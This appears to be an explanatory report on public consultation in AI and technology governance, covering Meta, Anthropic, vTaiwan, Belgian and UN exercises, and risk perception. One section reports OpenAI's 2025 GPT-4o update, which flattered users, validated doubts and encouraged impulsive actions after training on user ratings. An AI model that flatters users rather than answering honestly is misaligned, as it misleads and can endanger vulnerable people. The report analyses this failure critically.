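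### Meta's forums

Meta's forums gave people more opportunity to deliberate than the other companies' exercises did. The company ran the first in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment on Meta's virtual reality platform in small online groups. Forums in 2023 and 2024 covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep people's data.

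Stanford's lab specialises in deliberative polling, a method James Fishkin developed. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how opinions changed. Organisers can also survey a similar group that did not deliberate, to rule out changes caused by the news. Anthropic and OpenAI recorded what people thought at one moment, so their exercises couldn't show whether anyone would have thought differently after hearing more.

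A change in participants' opinions is evidence about safety only if the company acts on it and someone then checks whether harm falls. Checking would be fairly easy for harassment in virtual reality, because a company could try a rule in some spaces but not others and compare the number of reports.

Landemore praises the forums for showing that deliberation can work at a large scale, but she doesn't name any rule that Meta changed as a result. She wants a standing institution to replace "one-off pilots measuring sentiment". Rose, who helped build the programme when he worked at Meta, writes that companies and governments saw many early consultations on AI as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their main decisions. He adds that Meta's work with Stanford has grown into a consortium of several companies. This could make it harder for one company to ignore a popular recommendation,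 because its competitors would have heard the same advice, but it could also let every member wait for the others to act first.

### Anthropic's interviews and the 2026 constitution

In Anthropic's largest exercise, in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked Claude users what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what worried them. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people answered within seven days, in 70 languages. Claude sorted the answers into categories.

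The most common wish, expressed by 19 per cent, was to do better work, according to daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In answer to a separate question, 81 per cent of all participants said AI had already taken steps towards what they wanted. Sim, in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*, quotes Anthropic's finding that hope and alarm usually coexisted in the same person rather than dividing people into opposing camps.

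Open questions can uncover problems that a multiple-choice survey would miss. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably among their students. Like the Cumbrian farmers, they noticed a possible hazard early because it affected them. They may be wrong about the cause, but researchers can use their reports to decide what to investigate.

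Claude users are a poor guide to public opinion, however. A separate survey, Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), covered 51,993 Americans, including people who didn't use AI. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who never used it. The people who used AI most, at work and at home, also trusted AI companies more and were less likely to want slower development. Interviewing 80,000 users makes the results more precise but doesn't correct this bias. Interviewees may also have been more polite about Claude because Claude asked the questions.

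In January 2026, the month after the interviews, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic treats it as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave, and all other training is supposed to be consistent with it. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who talk to the model. Anthropic published the interview results in March.

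Anthropic could reply that a constitution needs expert authors. Its first attempts to train the experimental models in 2023 went badly, and one model responded to "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful answers. The company also doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. This is a good reason for specialists to write the draft, but lay citizens could still review it. They could question the authors about the hardest trade-offs, as a Danish panel questions experts, and publish their objections. Anthropic says publishing the constitution lets people give useful feedback, but it hasn't promised to act on it.

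### The questions companies didn't put to a vote

The exercises that could change a product asked only how a chatbot should behave. None let participants decide whether a company should release a model, how fast it should develop the next one or who should audit it. Those decisions probably matter more for the worst risks, because a polite, unbiased chatbot can still run on a model that criminals could steal and use in an attack.

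Anthropic Public Record did ask about these wider questions. Participants chose up to three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity.

| Action | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Hold AI companies legally liable for harm | 47% |
| Put safety before growth | 44% |
| Create independent watchdogs with real power | 29% |
| Slow AI development for safety | 27% |

Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43 per cent. The poll didn't measure what people would want after learning how liability works or what the drawbacks of a slowdown would be. The answers also had no direct link to a decision. Anthropic calls its own proposals for compulsory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous models "relevant" to the findings, but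 doesn't say that the survey led to either.

The companies also controlled most of the evidence about these exercises. They chose the questions and the participants, decided which answers to use and published most of the results. Many of the best-informed outsiders have had ties to the companies. Landemore advised OpenAI and Rose worked for Meta. Saffron Huang, who led the Collective Intelligence Project's work on the public constitution, later joined Anthropic, as The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* notes. These ties don't make the outsiders' accounts false, and Landemore is critical of all three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing their data, which lets anyone check how the researchers edited the public's statements.

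A proper safety test could build on Anthropic's two-model experiment. An outside group would train one model on the company's principles and another on principles from a panel that had heard expert evidence. Testers who didn't know which was which would then try to get dangerous help from both. The test would need to be much larger than Anthropic's, which used 500 comparisons for each pair of models. If attacks succeeded 5 per cent of the time against one model and 4 per cent against the other, testers would need nearly 7,000 attempts on each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

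## What have governments and the United Nations tried?

Governments, universities and campaigners have consulted the public about digital technology and AI since at least 2015. Two consultations in Taiwan arguably changed a rule. The others produced advice that nobody had to follow. A global citizens' assembly on AI is still a proposal.

| Exercise | Participants | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
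| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | About 3,000 | Anyone, online | Changed a rule |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | Lay citizens chosen by lot | Advised |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | 447 | Mostly lay citizens chosen by lot | Changed a draft law, according to the ministry that commissioned it |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Lay citizens chosen by lot | Advised |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | 99 | Mostly stakeholders | Advised |
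| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Over 3,000 | Governments and stakeholders | Discussed AI but made no rules |
| Global citizens' assembly on AI | None yet | Lay citizens chosen by lot | Proposed |

### vTaiwan and Uber

In 2014, Taiwanese students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. According to Participedia, that December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v, a group of civic programmers, to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combines online voting with face-to-face meetings. Audrey Tang, who had helped the protesters with their communications, became digital minister in 2016 and later used this work as a main example of plurality.

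An early test was how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, which taxi drivers fiercely opposed. In the summer of 2015, about 3,000 people spent four weeks voting on statements in Polis, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that the votes revealed two groups, and that Uber's opponents outnumbered its supporters about two to one. Members of each group then wrote statements that might appeal to the other, on subjects such as passenger safety and insurance.

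Almost everyone supported seven statements, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be allowed to join several fleets. Tang took the seven into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along those lines. The results of GM Nation? were taken up much less.

But some of the seven statements that people agreed on were vague. A taxi driver and an Uber executive could both support "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime" while wanting opposite rules. Uber published its own analysis of the votes, in which 81 per cent of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34 per cent of people who hadn't. The company concluded that it should publicise its safety features better.

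The conflict resumed in 2019, when the transport ministry proposed new restrictions on the rental cars that Uber relied on. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had not consulted platforms, drivers or consumers. Uber had an interest in the outcome, but a survey by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2020) also lists Taiwan among the places whose rules keep Uber from competing directly with taxis. vTaiwan had helped the government write its first rules, but it had not settled how much competition taxi drivers should face.

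It is also unclear how much safer the first rules made passengers. Registration makes a driver easier to trace, and insurance compensates people after a crash. Showing that the rules reduced harm would require comparing accidents and assaults before and after the government introduced them, and the usual accounts of vTaiwan's success don't include that comparison.

### What became of vTaiwan

In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online sales of alcohol, which officials, merchants and children's advocates had argued over for years. Participants proposed that customers pay by credit card and collect the alcohol from convenience stores, to make it hard for children to buy. The government put these safeguards into a draft bill within weeks. A new president then took office and withdrew every pending bill, including this one, which never became law.

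That case shows why vTaiwan's success rate needs careful interpretation. In 2018 its website claimed that 80 per cent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action". Weyl and Tang later gave the same percentage for 28 issues and called the result "legislative action", in a passage reprinted in Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*. Legislative action can include drafting a bill that never becomes law and so protects nobody.

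The government never had to follow vTaiwan's recommendations, and it used the platform only for questions about the digital economy. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought the government should also have used it for pensions and labour law, which affect many more people. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth". He has since said that the government hasn't used it for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators don't take it seriously. Noveck, who had celebrated the platform, quotes him in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and admits that she had long feared as much.

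By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, according to the organisation People Powered, quoted in Scrapbox's *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025).

The method lasted longer inside the civil service. Tang said in a conversation published by archive.tw (2020) that a network of officials had handled 60 cases, about two a month, with a process modelled on vTaiwan. The government also runs Join, a petition website that had reached nearly 5 million of Taiwan's 23 million people by 2018. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point, and can refuse it only if it explains why.

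More than 10,000 people on Join voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and people who commit sexual assault or child abuse. Participants initially disagreed about whether caning was too harsh or too lenient, but they eventually united around statements about prevention. Officials began considering devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car. A yes-or-no petition would probably not have produced that idea.

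### The 2024 assembly and online fraud

In a conversation on archive.tw, Tang presents Taiwan's best-known consultation on AI as a response to fraudulent adverts that used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. The official question was broader. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics that participants discussed: whether platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users deal with those threats and raise standards.

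*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of just under 1 per cent. From these they drew a group balanced for age, sex and region, and they separately recruited some people who worked in the digital industry. In total, 447 people met online in 44 small groups on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. They watched short videos, discussed the options and put questions to experts. Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 of them completed surveys both before and after the event.

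Tang describes the group as statistically the same as the wider population. It matched the population on the traits the organisers had balanced, but 88 per cent of participants had been to college. About 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 per cent to match the national workforce. People who seldom go online, and may find a deepfake harder to recognise, had little say.

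Support for most of the proposed rules fell after the discussion.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
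| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The large fall in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that participants had learned about a drawback, perhaps that scammers could study a published algorithm to avoid detection. An ordinary poll would have shown only the initial 83 per cent support.

Other results were less useful to lawmakers. About 85 per cent of participants said platforms should bear primary responsibility for reliable information, and 86 per cent said the government should. At least 71 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the results don't show which should act first.

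In May 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in *Minister of Digital Affairs Audrey Tang Attended the Copenhagen Democracy Summit* (2024) that the government had adopted the assembly's conclusions as Articles 30 to 32 of a draft law against fraud. In its fuller report, the ministry says only that the results correspond to the draft. The draft prohibited fraudulent content in online adverts and required adverts to disclose deepfakes of people. Participants' support for labels fits the disclosure rule well. But none of the survey results in the ministry's report concerns adverts, and the government already had strong reasons to act against scams. The assembly probably helped the case for disclosure, but there is less reason to credit it with the other provisions.

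The legislature passed the law in July 2024. Earlier that month Meta had promised the ministry it would remove high-risk fraudulent accounts and adverts, but an editorial in Taipei Times (2024) observed ten days later that many scams were still appearing. An opinion piece in Taipei Times (2024) that August described "explosive growth" in AI-generated fake videos over the previous month.

Meta introduced further measures in September, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said it then saw fewer adverts that impersonated celebrities or promoted fake investments. The timing fits the idea that a legal duty worked better than a promise. But the ministry gave no figures, and it was judging a policy it had helped to write. Even with fewer fake adverts, people may have lost just as much money, since scammers can move to phone calls or private messages. Taiwan's experience still comes closer than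 most consultations to providing evidence about harm, because the law addressed a specific danger, and police and banks can count cases of it.

### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium's foreign ministry held a citizens' panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and chose 60 people by lot, according to Agence Europe (2024). The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. Its conclusions were supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029.

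The panel had an unusually vague mandate. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran it, explains in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members wrote a vision of what is and isn't desirable, not a list of recommendations. The first of their nine messages, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help human workers without replacing them. An official can praise that message without changing anything, because it doesn't specify what employers may or may not do.

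The panel also started too late to ask for additions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which negotiators had agreed on two months earlier. Press Club Brussels reported that participants were particularly concerned about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy didn't sufficiently address either. The Act does, however, require labels on deepfakes.

Officials responded mainly with thanks. A foreign ministry representative promised to pass the panel's work to politicians. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, congratulated the members and hoped that citizens and politicians would trust each other more as a result. That would be a gain in legitimacy, but neither official committed to changing policy.

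Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who observed the panel, were much more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel created an appearance of public support for policies that large technology companies had already influenced. "Citizenwashing" is their term for consulting people without seriously considering what they say. They describe several ways the organisers shaped the discussion.

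- Members received no initial briefing on what AI is. They did receive a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division.
- More than 40 experts spoke, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were absent.
- The organisers thought members had become too negative about AI, so they changed the choice of experts for the last weekend.
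- A moderator interrupted a member who asked why a session on defence had left out Israel's use of AI in war.

Changing the experts to correct the members' opinions is the most serious of these, because it lets the organiser steer the verdict. In a Danish consensus conference, by contrast, the organisers choose which experts to invite based on the panel's questions. Petit and Oleart's wider claim is harder to establish. The nine messages favoured investment and European competitiveness, as EU policy does, but the members might have favoured these anyway. Their complaints about deepfakes and the environment also show that they didn't simply approve existing policy.

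### Panels without a government sponsor

Britain's People's Panel on AI had even less connection to a decision. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for ministers, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, recruited 11 people by lot to attend the AI Fringe, a series of public talks around the summit. They questioned speakers, deliberated and presented recommendations at the end of the week, including a call for an ongoing public conversation about AI. The government hadn't commissioned the panel and didn't have to reply, but the exercise showed that a few lay people could follow a fast-moving policy debate and respond within days.

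In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. It met in person for four full days, compared with an afternoon in Taiwan. Because universities called the assembly, ministries could not choose the question to suit themselves, but they also had no responsibility to respond to the result.

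The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held in spring 2026, brought together 99 people for one day from government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a "stakeholder assembly". Many participants would know how hospitals buy software or who controls patient records, which 99 people chosen by lot probably would not. But their shared conclusions can't represent public opinion, because most participants came from organisations with an interest in the rules.

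Their recommendations were more specific than Belgium's nine messages. They wanted the law to require that any private company's use of NHS Scotland data benefit the public, and they wanted clearer rules on who is liable when an AI-informed medical decision harms a patient. Liability could improve safety by giving hospitals and suppliers a reason to check their systems.

The participants also asked the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, which is still a proposal. To support this, the university cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey is evidence that people want a say, but it does not show whether an assembly would make better decisions.

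### The UN Global Dialogue

National panels have no authority over companies abroad, so campaigners have also turned to the United Nations. In 2025 its member states created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and stakeholders discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 3,000 people attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments of 163 countries sent delegations, more than 60 ministers came, and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part.

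A separate scientific panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment of AI days before the meeting. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the panel is meant to supply evidence and the Dialogue is meant to turn it into direction for policymakers. Lay citizens have no formal place in either body.

Unlike any company's consultation so far, the Dialogue includes countries that build very little AI but will live with its effects. But with so many countries taking part, each had little time to speak. Five minutes for each of 163 delegations would have taken more than 13 hours. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements".

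The meeting ended with a non-binding summary in which its two co-chairs described areas of agreement, such as protecting children and helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to other AI summits. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. Its discussions will inform a UN review of digital policy at the end of that year, and any effect on rules would come after that.

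### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give ordinary people a regular role in such meetings. More than 50 people joined its first call in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). About 30 organisations now support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ugandan Women in AI and Missions Publiques. In May, Davies urged the Dialogue's co-chairs to make use of the public's desire to take part (*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

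In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies summarises the campaign's white paper, which asks leaders of international bodies to create "docking points", meaning fixed places in their meetings where they hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The white paper also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the staff who connect them to global meetings, and practitioners to share reliable briefing materials. For example, a group in Kampala could then discuss AI in local schools and expect delegates in New York to consider its conclusions.

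The value of a docking point depends on what delegates must do after listening. On Taiwan's Join platform, agencies must give reasons when they reject a popular petition, which is a useful minimum. Without that duty, a docking point would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

The white paper claims that participation builds legitimacy, breaks political deadlocks and makes policy harder for powerful interests to capture. Taiwan's talks on alcohol support the claim about deadlocks, at least until the new president intervened. The claim about capture is less certain, because Petit and Oleart accuse Belgium's panel of serving powerful interests. The paper's most promising proposal for safety is the community audit, in which local people check how an AI system affects them, because it could reveal faults in the system as well as people's opinions of it.

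Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the campaign contributed to a day of stakeholder events alongside the official meeting in Geneva. The campaign also launched its white paper there. On 31 July Citizens' Track on AI published practical steps for including citizens in the next Dialogue, which suggests that it hadn't yet secured a formal way for them to contribute.

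### Five designs for global deliberation

Some of the same organisations had already considered what a worldwide exercise might look like. In 2024 Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, set out five designs in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*.

1. Citizens review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports.
2. An independent global assembly deliberates on AI.
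3. Groups around the world hold their own dialogues, and organisers combine the results.
4. Software gathers and combines contributions from a very large number of people.
5. Organisers add AI to deliberations that are already planned on other subjects.

The first design would fit the UN's arrangements most easily. A panel of lay people could question the 40 scientists about their assessment, much as Danish citizens question experts, and send its own report to the Dialogue. Its members would also have the evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants lacked.

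A global assembly would have more freedom to choose its questions. A separate proposal is to ask such an assembly how fast frontier AI should advance. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That would be fair to the people AI affects, but the American government and American companies could easily dismiss an assembly with so few Americans.

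Local dialogues let people speak their own languages and discuss systems they use, though combining the results can lose a minority's concern. Software could include many more people, but it could also lose minority concerns, and the risk of fake participants is greater. Adding AI as a topic in a deliberation about something else costs the least, but it gives members less time to learn about a difficult subject.

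No international body has given any of the five a formal role in its decisions on AI. The third has advanced furthest within the Citizens' Track, which held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington in September 2026 to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

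## Can participation make a technology less safe?

Public participation can make a technology less safe. Public alarm about nuclear power in Germany probably led to more deaths from coal pollution, and user ratings helped make ChatGPT overly flattering in 2025. Neither case involved lay citizens who had studied and discussed the evidence, so supporters of deliberation can fairly say that these cases are not evidence against it. But some dangers remain even when participants deliberate well.

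### Dread and unfamiliarity

Lay people and experts often disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and so did a group of students, but experts put it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, while League members ranked them 22nd.

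Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). People had rated many hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Researchers grouped the qualities that tended to go together into two factors, which accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first was dread, which was high for hazards that people felt unable to control and thought could kill many of them at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more lay people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' rankings followed the number of deaths expected each year much more closely than lay people's did.

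Lay people also overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, according to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). Participants in the study thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Governments that act on these estimates may spend heavily on a rare danger and neglect a common one.

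The League members and students called nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. They were thinking about a disaster, so their fear wasn't simply a mistake about numbers.

Suppose the pollution from one power station kills 100 people a year, while another station has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000. The second station kills 50 people a year on average. Someone who understands both figures might still choose the first, because losing 5,000 people at once can destroy a town. If the government respects this choice, twice as many people will die on average. More information wouldn't change the choice, because it rests on a value judgment.

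Frontier AI is likely to seem unfamiliar because it is new and hard to understand, and to arouse dread because some researchers think it could cause a catastrophe. Lay people may therefore fear it more than its record so far justifies. However, past deaths are a poor guide to the risks of a technology that changes every few months, and experts who rely on them could underestimate the danger.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

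In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government closed the oldest ones, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022) estimated that closing the reactors had cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people. Jarvis's co-author Olivier Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022) that the researchers trained a machine learning model on power plant data from 2010 to 2019, then predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for the faster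 growth of renewables.

An earlier 2019 version of the study estimated about 1,100 deaths a year. It also estimated a total cost of about $12 billion a year, which is above the range the researchers later published, so its death estimate may be too high as well. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors. If that total covers the 12 years to 2023, it averages just under 500 deaths a year, less than half the 2019 estimate. Both estimates suggest that hundreds of people died each year.

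The closures also removed the risk of an accident at those reactors. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then roughly €175 billion. The German closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so they would be worth their cost only if they prevented an accident of that size every 22 to 58 years. The world's 430 or so reactors had two such accidents in the 25 years to 2011. At that rate, the ten German reactors that had closed by 2019 would have had one about every 540 years. An accident in a crowded part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima did, but it would have to cost about ten times as much for the closures to be worth their cost.

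Public pressure was an important cause of the policy, though not the only one. Time reported in March 2011 that Merkel had changed course because she feared public concern would turn against her, shortly before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had held since 1953. Her economy minister told business leaders that the temporary closures were a political ploy, according to leaked minutes described by PRI (2011), an American public radio organisation. Her party lost the state. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her mind.

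The pressure also began long before Fukushima. An earlier government passed a law in 2002 to close the reactors by about 2022, so the 2011 decision largely restored a policy Merkel had abandoned a few months earlier. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* calls the closures the result of "a fifty-year democratic process of risk appraisal". The foundation has ties to Germany's Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. But the policy was popular. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported it, and suggests that people notice the danger of a reactor more easily than they can trace a death to a particular coal plant.

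Before parliament voted, Merkel asked the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply for advice. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), lists 17 members, including professors, former politicians, a cardinal and a Protestant bishop. After eight weeks, they concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. None of them served as a lay citizen, so people with considerable expertise reached the same conclusion as the public.

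Germany's experience is good evidence that public fear can push a government towards a deadlier source of energy. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of deliberation, because nobody asked a representative group of Germans to compare the risks of nuclear power and coal before the government decided.

### South Korea's reactor deliberation

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30 per cent complete. His government suspended construction and asked a citizens' panel for a recommendation.

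The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people by phone and chose 500 of them to match the population in age, sex and opinion about the reactors. The 471 who finished the process studied material from both sides for about a month, then spent three days together in October questioning experts and talking in moderated groups.

| | Resume construction | Stop construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
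| Opening survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| End of the deliberation | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final vote, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

The committee in charge recommended that construction resume. The government agreed within days, although Moon had campaigned against it. But 53 per cent of the panel's members wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government also went ahead with its plans to cancel other new reactors.

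Most of the rise in support from 37 to 60 per cent came from undecided members making up their minds. Among those who had an opinion at the start, 57 per cent already wanted construction to resume, so the undecided seem to have divided in roughly the same way as everyone else. The exercise also had no comparison group, and the public argument may have changed opinions outside the panel too. Members knew that the country had already spent more than a trillion won on the reactors, a reason to finish them that had nothing to do with safety.

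It would therefore be wrong to say that deliberation cured the panel of an irrational fear. But Slovic's findings might lead one to expect lay people to reject nuclear power whenever they could, especially six years after Fukushima, and the panel did not. It also distinguished between finishing two reactors and building more. Whether the decision made South Koreans safer is still unknown. The reactors may replace coal, but several million people live near them.

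### Can discussion make people more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that discussion reliably improves judgment. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he argues that after discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. If most people in a room are slightly worried about a technology, they will hear more arguments for worrying than against. Some may also exaggerate their concern to win the others' approval.

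Sunstein tested this with David Schkade and Reid Hastie in Colorado in 2005. They gathered about 60 people in small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed with each other less, so anyone who saw only the final answers might have mistaken the agreement for strong evidence.

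The Colorado groups consisted of like-minded people, with no moderator and no balanced briefing. By contrast, America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Texas in 2019, brought together more than 500 voters from across the United States in mixed, moderated groups with balanced briefing papers. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group.

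The two American events differed in so many ways that it isn't clear which feature explains their different results. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested one feature, moderation, by putting like-minded people into groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups talked freely, while others had a facilitator and rules about respecting and justifying opinions. People's views became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the facilitated ones. Good moderation therefore seems to help even if an organiser fails to recruit a mixed group.

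Polarisation is therefore mainly a problem of how discussions are designed, and it affects experts too. Engineers who all want to release a model can talk each other into greater confidence as easily as worried residents can talk each other into greater alarm. A more extreme view isn't always worse, because people who have underestimated a danger move closer to the truth as they become more worried. Moderators can prevent the drift that comes from hearing only one side, but someone still has to decide which sides to include, and Belgium's panel on AI showed how organisers can misuse that choice.

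### When users reward flattery

Far more people can rate a model's answers than could sit on a panel, but rating takes much less thought. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

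OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had trained the updated model partly on a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving user ratings more weight in training can teach a model to flatter people instead of answering honestly. Suppose an honest answer gets 80 points on the main score and 60 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 60 and 90. If ratings count for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 78 to 63. If they count for half, the flattering answer does, by 75 to 70. The model can learn to flatter without anyone deciding that it should, because each user, rating one answer at a time, slightly prefers praise.

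Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests and trial users seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. None of the tests that could block a release checked for flattery. OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight relative to its experts' judgment.

Giving a thumbs-up is only a weak form of participation. Users were reacting to answers about their own lives, and most probably did not know they were influencing how the model would treat other people. If OpenAI had asked them whether a chatbot should praise someone for stopping essential medicine, they would presumably have said no. Public complaints also helped get the update withdrawn within days. As part of its response, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

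### Vetoes work in both directions

Participants with real power can block a decision, and Arnstein's ladder counts a veto as one of the highest forms of participation. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that existing policy becomes harder to change as more people or institutions must agree to the change. If one body has an 80 per cent chance of approving a new safety rule, five independent bodies, each with the same chance, have only a 33 per cent chance of all approving it. Requiring more approvals makes a dangerous project less likely to go ahead in the same way.

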